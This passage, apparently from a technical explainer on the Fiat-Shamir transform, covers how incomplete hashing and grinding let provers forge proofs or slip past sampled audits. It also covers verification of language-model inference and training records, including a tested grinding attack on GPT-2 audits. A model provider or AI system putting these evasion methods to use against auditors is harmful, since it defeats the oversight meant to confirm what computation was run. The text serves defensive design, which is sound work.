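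The colouring proof fails badly here, since each challenge rescues the prover with probability 5/6. Sumcheck does well. A sumcheck conversation is doomed as long as the prover is defending a false number, and a random point rescues it with probability at most $d/q$, the per-round error from before. With degree 3 and a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, as in the 20-round example, this is about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. A prover that computes $2^{40}$ hashes then gets a false sum accepted with probability at most about 1.4 in a million, which may be too high for a proof that protects large sums of money. In a field of $2^{128}$ elements, even a prover that computes $2^{80}$ hashes succeeds with probability at most about one in 90 trillion.

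### When the hash leaves something out

These guarantees assume that the hash covers the claim and every earlier message. Suppose a careless version of Schnorr's protocol computes $c$ from $\alpha$ alone. A forger picks $\alpha=6$ without knowing which power of 2 it is, and the hash gives, say, $c=3$. The forger then picks $z=5$ and looks for a $\gamma$ that fits:

$$\gamma=\left(\frac{2^z}{\alpha}\right)^{1/c}=\left(\frac{9}{6}\right)^{1/3}=13^{4}=18 \pmod{23},$$

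where $1/3$ is 4 because exponents count modulo 11. The check passes, since $6\cdot18^3=78$, which is 9 modulo 23, the same as $2^5$. The forger has "proved" that it knows the secret behind 18, although it never used that secret. If the hash had covered $\gamma$, any change to $\gamma$ would also have changed $c$.

The forger can't choose $\gamma$ freely, so it can't use this attack to impersonate someone whose $\gamma$ is already public. The same omission does more harm if the claim is the output of a program. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes it in six systems for proving that a program ran correctly: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64. In each, the verifier's equations used a value that the hash did not include when it produced the challenge.

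The sumcheck example, in which the eight values of $g(x,y,z)$ add up to 12, shows how such an attack works. Each round's polynomial has to match the previous claim, so practical systems let the prover leave out one coefficient, which the verifier works out from that claim. Suppose the hash covers the coefficients that the prover sends but not the claimed sum $s$. The prover sends only zeros, and the hashes give the points 5, 4 and 10. The verifier fills in the missing coefficients, gets $sx$, $5sy$ and $20sz$ in the three rounds, and finally compares $200s$ with $g(5,4,10)=27$. The prover now solves $200s=27$ modulo 101 and claims that the sum is 37, which passes every check.

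Jolt had a flaw of this type, which an attacker could exploit by solving a small set of linear equations for several values the hash did not cover. In Ceno, the equations reduced to a quadratic. OtterSec's researchers asked readers, as an exercise, to use the flaws in Jolt and Nexus to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. On a blockchain, they write, a forger could have received \$1 million from nothing. The developers fixed all six systems between October 2025 and March 2026, each with a line or two of code.

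OtterSec gives several reasons for the repeated mistake. Most academic papers describe the interactive protocol, in which the verifier plainly has the claim before it tosses any coins, and leave programmers to decide what to hash. In a system built from several modules, the programmers of each module may assume that another one does the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so programmers are tempted to skip whatever seems safe to omit. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because they run honest provers. Some systems now hash every message automatically as the prover sends it. Binius64 was designed this way, but its public inputs reached the verifier by another route and nobody added them to the hash.

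Ciobotaru and colleagues' paper, published in 2026, describes an implementation that hashed the claim properly but left out two later messages. It concerned PLONK, a widely used proof system whose verifier checks claims about polynomials at two points. Each claim comes with its own short proof, $W_1$ or $W_2$. To save work, the verifier draws one last random number $u$ and tests both at once. If the two checks are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the combined test passes only if

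$$e_1+u\,e_2=0.$$

The errors are very unlikely to cancel if the prover has to fix $W_1$ and $W_2$ before it learns $u$. The faulty program computed $u$ without hashing $W_1$ and $W_2$, so a forger could learn $u$ first and then solve two linear equations for values of $W_1$ and $W_2$ that make the errors cancel. The equations have a solution except in a few degenerate cases, and the verifier always accepts the resulting proof. The researchers wrote a working attack that could forge a proof for any public input.

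They found the flaw in September 2023 while auditing unreleased software for Linea, a rollup, and the maintainers announced a fix the next month. They warn that programmers may take less care over a challenge like $u$, which only the verifier uses. They advise computing every challenge with the same rigour and following the order of the interactive protocol exactly.

### When the hash covers everything

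A careful programmer can avoid all of these mistakes. But the protocol can still fail in another way even if the hash covers every message, because a real hash function is a short program rather than a random oracle. A protocol that handles programs can be made to handle the hash function's own program.

In 2003 Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai deliberately constructed identification protocols that are secure with a live verifier but insecure after the Fiat-Shamir transform, whichever hash function the designer picks. Arnon and Yogev give a simple example of a similar protocol. The prover claims to know a secret input $w$ for which a circuit $C$ outputs $y$. It first sends a commitment to $w$. The verifier replies with a random string $\rho$, and the prover then reveals $C$ and $w$. The verifier accepts if $C$ outputs $y$, but it also accepts if $C$ outputs a 0 followed by $\rho$.

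With a live verifier, the second option does no harm, because the prover fixes $C$ and $w$ before seeing $\rho$ and the circuit's output can match it only by chance. With a hashed challenge, a forger can write a circuit that computes the commitment to $w$, hashes it with the rest of the conversation, and outputs a 0 followed by the resulting hash, which is $\rho$. The hash also covers a short digest of the circuit, which the circuit can't contain, but the forger can include the digest in $w$. If $y$ begins with a 1, no input makes the circuit output $y$, yet the verifier always accepts.

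No sensible designer would include the second option, but *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, showed that a standard proof system based on GKR fails as well. GKR tests the claimed outputs only by checking the value of their polynomial at one random point. Suppose the circuit really outputs 3, 5, 2 and 7, as in the earlier example, but the prover claims 3, 9, 2 and 10, so two of the claimed outputs are wrong. The polynomial for the true outputs is $3-a+2b+3ab$, and the polynomial for the claimed outputs is $3-a+6b+2ab$. If the hash gives the point $(4,6)$, both polynomials equal 83 there. The prover can then follow the rest of the protocol honestly, because everything else it has to show is true.

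An ordinary circuit would almost never produce outputs that happen to agree with a false claim at the random point. A malicious circuit can compute the hash to get the point, then produce outputs that agree with the claim there. The prover can supply any values the circuit needs for the hash through the private input. GKR makes this attack easier because the prover never commits to the circuit's intermediate values.

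The attack requires the prover to get a circuit that can compute the hash function accepted as the program to be checked. General-purpose proof systems handle such circuits routinely. The paper also shows how to construct, for any circuit and any desired output, a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but comes with a valid proof that it gave the desired output, so testing the second circuit on sample inputs would reveal nothing wrong.

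The result doesn't show that an outsider can forge a proof about an honestly written program that has no hash function hidden in it, and it doesn't reveal a weakness in any particular hash function. It also doesn't apply to interactive GKR, because no circuit can compute coins that the verifier hasn't tossed yet. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* calls the danger to other proof systems an open question.

Khovratovich and his co-authors suggested restricting circuits so that they can't compute the hash, or choosing a hash that takes more work to compute. Arnon and Yogev consider this highly impractical, because designers keep hash functions simple and fast while proof systems are meant to check large circuits. They propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its messages to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the messages again with the solution to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle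 takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit can't compute the challenge. Putting the solution in the private input doesn't work either, because the puzzle depends on the prover's commitment to that input. The verifier can check a solution quickly. Nobody should be able to solve the puzzle early by a lucky guess, which rules out the kind used in Bitcoin.

Arnon and Yogev prove their version sound in a model where circuits can also query the random oracle. The standard transform fails in this model. Their proof covers three-message protocols, and they leave longer ones to future work. They caution that an attacker could still exploit weaknesses in a real hash function that their model doesn't capture.

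Experts disagree about how much the attack matters in practice. Arnon and Yogev write that attacks of this kind cast serious doubt on deployed systems. The security writer Bruce Schneier found the result exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), he describes the circumstances as "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" than in earlier work. He does say the result rules out any general proof that the transform is secure.

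The practical risk depends largely on who writes the program. A bank that proves something about a program its regulator wrote cannot hide a hash function in it. An AI developer would normally write its own training code, so a verifier relying on such a proof would have to inspect the code or require a standard version.

### Security without random oracles

Despite these failures, replacing the verifier's coins with a hash function can be proved secure for particular protocols. Many of these proofs rely on a property called correlation intractability. In the colouring proof, the sealed colours determine which challenges a false claim would survive. A hash function is correlation intractable for this protocol if nobody can find sealed colours whose hash is one of those challenges. A random oracle is an idealization, but real functions can have this property, and cryptographers have built such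 functions from standard assumptions about hard problems. Arnon and Yogev say that these constructions are often too inefficient to be practical, and nearly all the short proofs in use today still rely on the assumption that an ordinary hash function is random enough.

*Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) extends such results to protocols in which the prover sends a long encoded proof in each of several rounds and the verifier reads only a few places. The construction starts from Kilian's method of committing to a long proof, uses a commitment scheme with special properties, and then applies Fiat-Shamir. The resulting proofs are secure without random oracles and reveal nothing except that the claim is true.

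### The hash functions themselves

When a live challenge follows a hash commitment, the hash function only needs to be collision-resistant. Fiat-Shamir depends more heavily on the hash function because the outputs must also be unpredictable enough to serve as the verifier's coins. In 2026, researchers raised doubts about the security of several of the relevant functions.

Poseidon, a hash function designed for proof systems, received the most attention. Proving that someone computed SHA-256 correctly can take tens of thousands of simple constraints, while Poseidon often needs only hundreds. In *Skipping Class*, Merz and Rodríguez García (2026) improved attacks on Poseidon's successor, Poseidon2, by exploiting the structure of its internal matrices. In *Top Gun*, Sanso and Vitto (2026) introduced another algebraic method but write that the recommended versions remain secure. In August, *Midpoint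 Reset* (Jo, 2026) reported a collision in Poseidon with its full number of rounds, but only after Jo chose one of the matrices to suit the function's fixed constants. A prover might exploit this if it could choose the matrix, but could not if it had to use a standard version.

The same month, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation announced that the foundation would drop Poseidon from its plans for Ethereum's main chain in favour of SHA or BLAKE, two older families of hash functions. According to Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, the foundation made the change because newer proof systems had become fast enough to handle ordinary hash functions, not because a break in Poseidon forced it to.

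Khovratovich, who helped design both Poseidon and the attack on GKR, argues that a hash function should be trusted only after independent researchers have publicly tried to break it and failed. *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) cites the contest that produced SHA-3, in which one of 64 submissions won after five years of published attacks.

AI models now do some of this work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the cipher AES, neither of which is a hash function. Ivezic adds that the same effort improved attacks on Poseidon and on SHA-1, an old hash function, by less than a factor of ten. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson concludes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that language models will not break symmetric cryptography,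 the branch that includes hash functions. He points out that Claude found no attack on full-strength AES.

It is unclear whether recently reported cryptographic discoveries affect hash functions. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

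If someone breaks a hash function, a forger could produce a new Fiat-Shamir proof that uses it and backdate the proof. A reader could then trust an older proof based on that function only with separate evidence that it existed before the break.

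## How can a sampled audit stop the prover from redrawing its challenge?

A hash of the prover's own messages is a safe source of challenges for a proof with an error of $2^{-128}$, but not for a spot-check that misses a given piece of cheating half the time. If a hash of the Merkle root determines the sample, the prover can look at the sample before sending anything. If the sample includes a bad item, the prover can change something harmless, such as the random string in one leaf, which changes the root and therefore the sample. The prover can repeat this until the sample has no bad items, and the verifier sees only the last try. Cryptographers call this "grinding".

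If a sample has probability $q$ of missing every bad item, the prover needs $1/q$ tries on average to draw one that does. An audit that catches a cheat 99% of the time can therefore be beaten in about 100 tries. Forbidding random strings would not help, because the prover made up the bad items and can change them to redraw the challenge.

For example, suppose a record has a million steps and the verifier checks each one with a probability of 1%, using a hash of the root and the step's number to decide. If $b$ steps are bad, the probability that the verifier checks none of them is $q=0.99^b$.

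| Bad steps | Chance that a sample misses them all | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 23,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 540 million | 540 million |
| 8,828 | $2^{-128}$ | $3.4\times10^{38}$ |

A verifier that draws the sample itself after receiving the root catches a record with 1,000 bad steps 99.996% of the time. A prover that can redraw the sample needs about 120 hashes per try, 20 to update the tree and around 100 to check bad steps until it finds one in the sample. At a billion hashes a second, it gets 1,000 bad steps past the audit in about 3 milliseconds, and 2,000 in about a minute. The chance that a single draw misses every bad step falls to $2^{-128}$ only when about 8,800 steps are bad, almost 0.9% of the record.

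The verifier can compensate with a larger sample. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, takes this approach in a system for checking that a company ran the language model it advertises. Song assumes that a dishonest company may draw $2^{64}$ challenges over the lifetime of the service, counting every abandoned and repeated proof, and still wants the total chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$. If at least a share $s$ of the work is bad, $k$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$. Half of the permitted error is reserved for other failures, so $k$ has to satisfy

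$$2^{64}(1-s)^k\le 2^{-41}.$$

For $s=1/2$ this gives 105 samples, and for $s=1/10$ it gives 691. The system draws that many from each of three pools, so the default of $s=1/2$ requires 315 samples per proof. The guarantee covers only cheating above the chosen share, so at the default setting a company could skip just under half of the work in every response and still pass.

Song also describes a mode in which a client or auditor records the company's commitment and only then releases an unpredictable seed. This mode needs 51 samples per pool, partly because it allows a larger error of $2^{-20}$. The first mode would need 85 samples at that error. The rest of the reduction comes from allowing for $2^{30}$ draws instead of $2^{64}$.

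### A grinding test on a language model

*Seal, Then Sample* (Youki Lim and Sam Yong, September 2026) measures how little work grinding takes in practice. Lim and Yong designed a method for checking that a remote computer ran a particular language model on a customer's prompt. They have a commercial interest in its adoption, because both work for TrueOpen, which funded the research and plans to use the method in its own network for running models.

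A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a table of numbers that becomes the next layer's input. Lim and Yong cut this series into chunks, 163 of them for Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers. The prover commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks, a step Lim and Yong call sealing. Neighbouring chunks share the commitment at their boundary, as in Sanjaya and colleagues' split proofs. The full list of commitments is called the manifest.

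A challenge selects some of the chunks only after the record is sealed. For each selected chunk, the prover uses sumcheck and related methods to show that the committed outputs follow from the committed inputs and weights. It always proves the first and last chunks too, because they tie the record to the customer's prompt and the answer the customer received.

In the test on Llama-2-70B, the prover sealed all 163 chunks and proved five: the first, the last and three of the other 161. If one of those 161 chunks is bad, the audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of selecting it. A verifier would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 for a 95% chance. The method can pack several customers' requests into one record to save work, but the requests then share one sample, so twelve packed requests give the verifier only one chance to catch a bad chunk.

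Sealing and proving took 21 minutes, and the verifier checked the result in 46 seconds without seeing the weights. Running the model beforehand, in the whole-number arithmetic the proofs require, took 13.5 hours. For TinyLlama, a smaller model, proving a sample of seven of the 47 chunks took 22% as long as proving all of them, but a single bad chunk among the middle 45 had only an 11% chance of being selected.

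Lim and Yong tested grinding on GPT-2, which has 25 chunks besides the first and last. Their attacker replaces the numbers at one boundary, which makes the chunks on both sides of it bad. It then hashes the manifest to find out which chunks will be sampled. If the sample includes either bad chunk, the attacker makes up new numbers for the same boundary, commits to them and checks the new sample. It never reruns the model, and each try takes about 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop. Lim and Yong repeated the attack 200 times for each sample size. As a control, they kept one manifest fixed and drew 2,000 different challenges for it.

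| Chunks sampled out of 25 | Chance that one sample misses both bad chunks | Escapes with a fixed manifest | Expected tries | Average tries in the test | Most tries in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 91.2% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 3 |
| 3 | 77% | 75.5% | 1.30 | 1.35 | 5 |
| 5 | 63% | 61.7% | 1.58 | 1.64 | 6 |
| 10 | 35% | 33.9% | 2.86 | 3.00 | 16 |

The longest attack took 16 tries and a fifth of a second. With a fixed manifest and ten sampled chunks, the attacker escaped detection only about a third of the time, but an attacker that could redraw the challenge always escaped eventually. Sampling more chunks barely slows the search. If the verifier sampled 23 of the 25 chunks, one sample in 300 would still miss both bad ones, and the attacker would find such a sample in about four seconds. The verifier would have to sample at least 24 chunks to guarantee including a bad one.

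On Llama-2-70B, an attacker would need an average of only 1.04 draws to get a challenge whose three samples miss both bad chunks.

### One commitment for each challenge

Lim and Yong conclude that the challenge must come from outside the prover. In their scheme, the auditor gives each job an identifier tied to the model, the request, the claimed answer and the sampling rules. A registration service records exactly one manifest for that job before anyone can know the challenge. The auditor then sends a fresh random number, or both sides use a public random value whose publication time they agreed on in advance.

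A prover that must record its manifest before the challenge can still redraw the challenge by recording several manifests. Suppose an audit catches a certain cheat 99% of the time, and the prover records 100 manifests before the challenge. There is a 63% chance that at least one escapes detection, and the prover can then present that one as its real record. Similarly, a prover that can choose which old public value to use can search the archive for a convenient one.

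A reported crash must not lead to a new draw either. A retry has to keep the original manifest and challenge, and the service has to record missed deadlines. The verifier needs both a timestamp on the challenge and evidence of when the manifest became binding.

Lim and Yong's software can accept a challenge from outside, but whoever deploys it has to add the registration service and a connection to a live source of public randomness. In their speed measurements, they used a hash of the manifest to choose the sample.

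### Who can predict, steer or withhold the challenge?

The rule of one commitment per challenge leaves open where the challenge comes from. Each source requires trust in someone.

| Source of the challenge | Who could know it early | Who could steer it | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the verifier draws after the commitment | The verifier | The verifier | The verifier |
| A seed the verifier seals first and opens later | The verifier | The verifier, but only before sealing it | The verifier |
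| A joint coin toss | Whoever opens last, by one message | Nobody, unless quitting leads to a new toss | Whoever opens last |
| A beacon with one operator | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| A beacon with many operators | A large enough group of them | Nobody, once they have set up the key | A large enough group of them |
| Public contributions and a delay function | Someone with much faster hardware | Someone with much faster hardware | Nobody |
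| A slow hash of the commitment | The prover | The prover, by paying for more tries | Nobody |

The simplest choice is a fresh number from the verifier, which the prover can't predict or influence. This is good enough if only the verifier has to be convinced. Outsiders have less reason to trust the number, because a friendly verifier could have told it to the prover days earlier, and a hostile one could pick the items it most wants to see, such as those that reveal a competitor's methods, and call the choice random.

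The verifier can publish a hash of its seed before the prover commits and reveal the seed afterwards, so that it can't choose a sample to fit the record. The seed has to be long, or the prover could find it by hashing every possibility. The verifier also has to keep the seed secret until the prover has committed, which may take months if the prover's job is long.

Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes a network that assigns computing tasks through a blockchain. The customer's application posts a hash commitment to the task's identifier before the blockchain generates a sampling seed, so the application can't choose an identifier to suit the seed.

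### Tossing a coin by telephone

The prover and verifier can also produce the challenge together. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagines a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, living in different cities, who want to toss a coin for the car. Neither will accept a toss that only the other can see, so Alice picks a random number $x$ and sends Bob $f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that gives no hint of whether $x$ is even or odd. Bob guesses which it is, Alice reveals $x$, and Bob checks that it matches $f(x)$. This prevents Alice from changing her number after hearing the guess and leaves Bob with no better than an even chance of guessing correctly.

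In an audit, the prover can commit to a random number $a$ together with its record. The verifier replies with a random number $b$, the prover reveals $a$, and the last digits of $a+b$ become the seed. With two-digit numbers, 37 and 85 add up to 122, so the seed is 22. The seed is random as long as at least one party picked its number at random, so neither has to trust the other.

But one side always learns the result first. Once the prover has $b$, it can work out the seed and the sample before the verifier can. It can no longer change its record or $a$, but it can stop answering and blame the connection. To deal with this, Blum's protocol has both sides sign their messages, so that if either one walks away from an unwelcome result, the other can go to a judge, who orders them to finish.

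Without a judge, whoever reveals last has an advantage. Suppose Alice hangs up when she sees that she has lost, and Bob tosses his own coin to settle the matter. Alice wins half the time on the first toss and half of the remaining times on the second, or 75% in all. In the GPT-2 test with ten sampled chunks, allowing one restart without penalty would raise a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection from 35% to 58%.

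Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol for two parties can remove this advantage completely. He considered protocols in which an honest party must end up with a coin toss even if the other one quits. If a protocol has $r$ rounds and two honest parties always agree on the result, one of the two can shift the odds by at least

$$\frac{1}{8r+2}$$

just by choosing when to quit. For one round this is 10 percentage points, and for 100 rounds about 0.12. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, later constructed a protocol in which nobody can shift the odds by more than about $1/(4r)$, roughly twice Cleve's minimum.

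An audit can avoid the problem because the verifier doesn't need to finish the coin toss if the prover quits. It can count quitting as a failed check, as in cut-and-choose, so the prover gains nothing by it. The prover should therefore open last. If the verifier opened last, it could abandon an audit whose sample it disliked, and the prover would have no comparable way to punish it.

With more than two parties, an honest majority can guarantee a fair coin toss even if the others quit. According to Moran and colleagues, efficient protocols for this have long been known, but they require that everyone can broadcast to the whole group. Cleve showed that the guarantee fails once half the parties are dishonest.

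### Public randomness at set times

A prover and verifier can use a randomness beacon instead of generating random bits together. The US standards agency NIST runs a prototype that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a sequence number, a timestamp, a signature and the hash of the previous value, so NIST can't change an old value without being detected. The prover and verifier can agree in advance to use, say, the first value published at least ten minutes after the prover registers its commitment. Anyone can later look up that value and repeat the draw.

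The chain of hashes protects values already published, but the operator could still produce tomorrow's values today and pass them to a friend. Verdict, a technology news site, illustrates the risk of relying on a single source of randomness with the Hot Lotto fraud in the United States. Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran the lottery, tampered with the software that drew the winning numbers so that he could predict them on certain dates.

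Users can reduce this risk by combining the values of two beacons, for example by adding them. But if one beacon publishes a second after the other, its operator could see the first value and then choose the second to get any sum it wants. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019), a draft standard for NIST, prevents this by publishing every value with a commitment to the random bits that the beacon will release next. The second beacon has then already committed to its contribution when the first publishes, and can't change it.

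The second operator could still claim an outage. If the parties then use the next minute's values, a dishonest operator working with the prover gets a new draw for every outage it fakes. Other users would notice the outages, so an operator couldn't fake them often without attracting attention. The parties should still agree beforehand on what happens if a value is missing.

The beacon drand divides trust among many organisations, each holding a share of a secret key. In every round, the members use their shares to sign the round's number, and any group above a set size can combine its partial signatures into a complete one. The random value is a hash of this signature. Each round has only one valid signature, so no member can influence the result. The last member to answer can't block it either, because the others can complete the signature without that member's share. However, a group large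 enough to produce the signature could secretly compute all future values, and the beacon stops if too many members are offline.

A beacon does not enforce the rule of one commitment per challenge. If a prover may withdraw its record and register a new one every minute, it gets a new draw every minute. In the GPT-2 test with ten sampled chunks, the prover would escape detection after about three minutes. In the record of a million steps, 1,000 bad steps would escape detection after about 16 days instead of 3 milliseconds, and a prover might still be willing to wait that long.

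### Slowing the search down

Delay functions take away the last contributor's advantage by preventing anyone from knowing the result in time to use it. A delay function is a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before, so extra processors don't make it faster. A common example is repeatedly squaring a number modulo a large number whose factors nobody knows. Some also produce a short proof that lets others check the result without repeating the calculation.

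Suppose a public list stays open for one minute, during which anyone can add a number, and the challenge is the output of a delay function that takes ten minutes to run on the whole list. The person who adds the last number can't learn its effect until at least nine minutes after the list closes. Nobody can withhold the result, because anyone can run the calculation. The designers must estimate how fast the best hardware is, because an attacker whose machine is more than ten times faster than they assumed could test numbers before the list closes.

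A delay function offers much less protection if its only input is the prover's commitment. The prover can prepare a thousand versions of its record and run the delay on a thousand processors at once, so if one try takes ten minutes, a thousand also take ten minutes.

Making each draw slow can still be enough if the prover cheats only to save computing time. Du and colleagues, who proposed sampling from a Merkle tree to check outsourced jobs, also designed a version without a live verifier. The prover hashes the tree's root to find out which results to open, using a deliberately slow hash, such as an ordinary hash repeated many times. An honest prover computes it once, while a cheating prover has to compute it again for every new draw.

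Suppose an honest prover needs 1,000 seconds for the job and has to open 50 sampled results. A prover that skips 10% of the work saves 100 seconds. A sample misses all the skipped results with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about 1 in 194, so the prover needs 193 extra draws on average. If each draw takes more than about half a second, redrawing takes longer than the skipped work would have. A prover that skips only 1% saves 10 seconds but needs just 0.65 extra draws on average, so each draw has to take more than about 15 seconds to cancel the saving.

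Skipping work never saves the prover time on average if each draw takes as long as the whole job divided by the number of samples, which is 20 seconds here. The verifier also has to compute the slow hash once. Opening 1,000 results instead of 50 would cut the required time per draw to one second, but the verifier would have to recompute all 1,000.

This calculation counts only the computing time the prover saves. A prover that earns \$1 million from one false result could still profit after thousands of 20-second draws. The required delay is also sufficient only if the prover can't compute the hash much faster than the designers expected. Slow hashes are therefore best suited to many independent results that each take little computation, where the only reason to cheat is to avoid work.

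### Dice and ballots

Election officials in several US states use a public draw in much the same way. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, and they examine more ballots if the sample casts doubt on the outcome. The risk limit is the highest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) cap it at 5% for statewide contests and 10% for countywide ones in audits that compare individual ballots with their electronic records.

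A Colorado county first prepares a list of where its ballots are stored and a file with the machine's reading of each ballot. It hashes both and uploads them to the state's audit software, which it must do even for a practice run before the election. In 2025, county clerks continued counting until 14 November, and the state held its public draw on 17 November (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025). Officials rolled twenty ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed, which a random number generator turned into a list of ballots to inspect.

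Anyone with the seed and the uploaded lists can work out which ballots officials should pull. If a county could edit its file after the dice roll that sets the seed, it could correct the records of the selected ballots and leave the others wrong. A 5% risk that the audit misses a wrong outcome is acceptable only because the state rolls the dice once. Officials who could secretly reroll until they liked the sample might get a wrong outcome past the audit after about 20 attempts.

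Colorado and Georgia hold the random draw for their election audits in public to prevent redrawing. For the 2020 audit, the Colorado Secretary of State's *Public Notice meeting to establish RLA random seed* (2020) invited people to watch staff roll the dice on a live stream and promised to publish the seed immediately. Georgia spreads the rolling among more people. *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (Homan, 2026) reports that twenty participants each rolled one die in May 2026, and the resulting number determined which batches of ballots election workers would check.

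Even with this arrangement, the last person to roll has a small theoretical advantage. Someone who knew the first nineteen digits and could control the last roll could choose among ten samples. If each sample had a 5% chance of missing a wrong outcome, at least one of the ten would miss it about 40% of the time. Controlling an earlier roll would be useless, because no one could foresee how the later rolls would change the sample.

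## What must a trainer commit to before a training run can be challenged?

A finished AI model's weights don't show which data produced them or how much computing the training took. A trainer that wants others to check its claims about either has to record the training run as it happens and commit to the record before anyone draws a sample from it.

### One step of training

Training changes a model's weights a little at a time. In each step, the trainer's program runs the model on a batch of data, works out how to move each weight to reduce the model's errors, and makes the move. The optimizer, the part of the program that decides the moves, usually keeps a running average of earlier ones. Some steps also use random numbers, for example to switch off parts of the network temporarily, and the program generates these from a seed. Each step is therefore a function:

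$$(w_{t+1},\,o_{t+1})=F(w_t,\,o_t,\,B_t,\,r).$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $o_t$ for the optimizer's state, $B_t$ for the batch and $r$ for the seed. The function $F$ covers the training code and its settings, such as the learning rate, which scales each weight update.

A verifier needs all of these to repeat a step. For example, a toy model might have a single weight $w$ and an optimizer that keeps a velocity $v$. For each data point $y$, the optimizer computes a new velocity, $v/2+(y-w)/2$, and adds it to $w$. If $w=2$, $v=1$ and $y=8$, the new velocity is 3.5 and the new weight is 5.5. A verifier that has $w$ and $y$ but not $v$ might assume that $v$ was zero, get a new weight of 5, and accuse an honest trainer of cheating.

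Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two extra numbers for every weight. The full state of a model with 8 billion weights therefore takes 96 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, but its hash is only 32 bytes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for settling disputes about outsourced training, took about 15 seconds to hash a state of this size on an ordinary processor.

Trainers usually save the training state only at intervals, as checkpoints. The verifier can load one checkpoint, run the recorded batches up to the next and compare the result with the saved state, without replaying anything earlier. The verifier can therefore check a random sample of the stretches between checkpoints.

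In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) define a training record as the procedure for setting the initial weights, the training algorithm and data for each stretch of training, and the sequence of checkpoints. Each checkpoint must follow from the one before, apart from a limited amount of hardware noise.

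### Who would want to check what?

A customer might want to check that a supplier followed the agreed training procedure. Srivastava and colleagues, whose method for settling training disputes came up earlier, give the example of an education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on the start-up's teaching material. The company could save money by training for less time than it claims, or add data that spreads misinformation.

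Regulators and treaty partners have other questions, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists several that they could answer from a training record: how much computing power the training used, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning, and how well the resulting model performs on agreed tests.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Replaying a stretch of training directly tests whether the recorded data and procedure produce the recorded weights. The amount of computing can be estimated from the size of the model and the data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 124 million weights trained on 8.8 billion tokens needs about $6.5\times10^{18}$ operations. Showing that a trainer did not use certain data is harder, because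 the record has to be complete as well as correct.

Legal limits based on computing power depend on self-reporting. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, but relies on the developers to estimate that number and report it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, warn that developers could falsify what they report about their training data, which limits how far anyone can trust an audit based on those reports.

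### Replaying the largest updates

The first well-known scheme for checking a training record was meant to settle who owns a model, since a thief who copies the weights doesn't have the history that led to them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record which data points it used in each step, along with hashes of the data and the training settings. The trainer encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it, and can publish the signature with a timestamp.

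The verifier measures how much the weights changed between neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch (one pass through the data), it replays the few stretches with the largest changes and accepts the record if every result is within a set distance of the recorded weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because genuine training usually changes the weights in small steps, while a forger who joins a made-up history to stolen weights is likely to leave a large jump somewhere.

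This rule saves work, but it depends only on the record, so a trainer can work out beforehand which stretches the verifier will replay. Suppose a record has 100 stretches, 20 of them false, and the verifier replays five. If the trainer can arrange for all five to be genuine, the verifier never catches the trainer. If the verifier instead draws five at random after the trainer has committed, it catches the trainer 68% of the time.

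A year later, all seven inventors of the scheme helped write a critique of it, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They showed that a forger could influence which updates the verifier replayed and exploit the distance the verifier allowed for hardware noise. Their forgeries passed with a fraction of the computation needed for earlier attacks. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how training works, and named commitments, especially to the dataset, as a promising direction.

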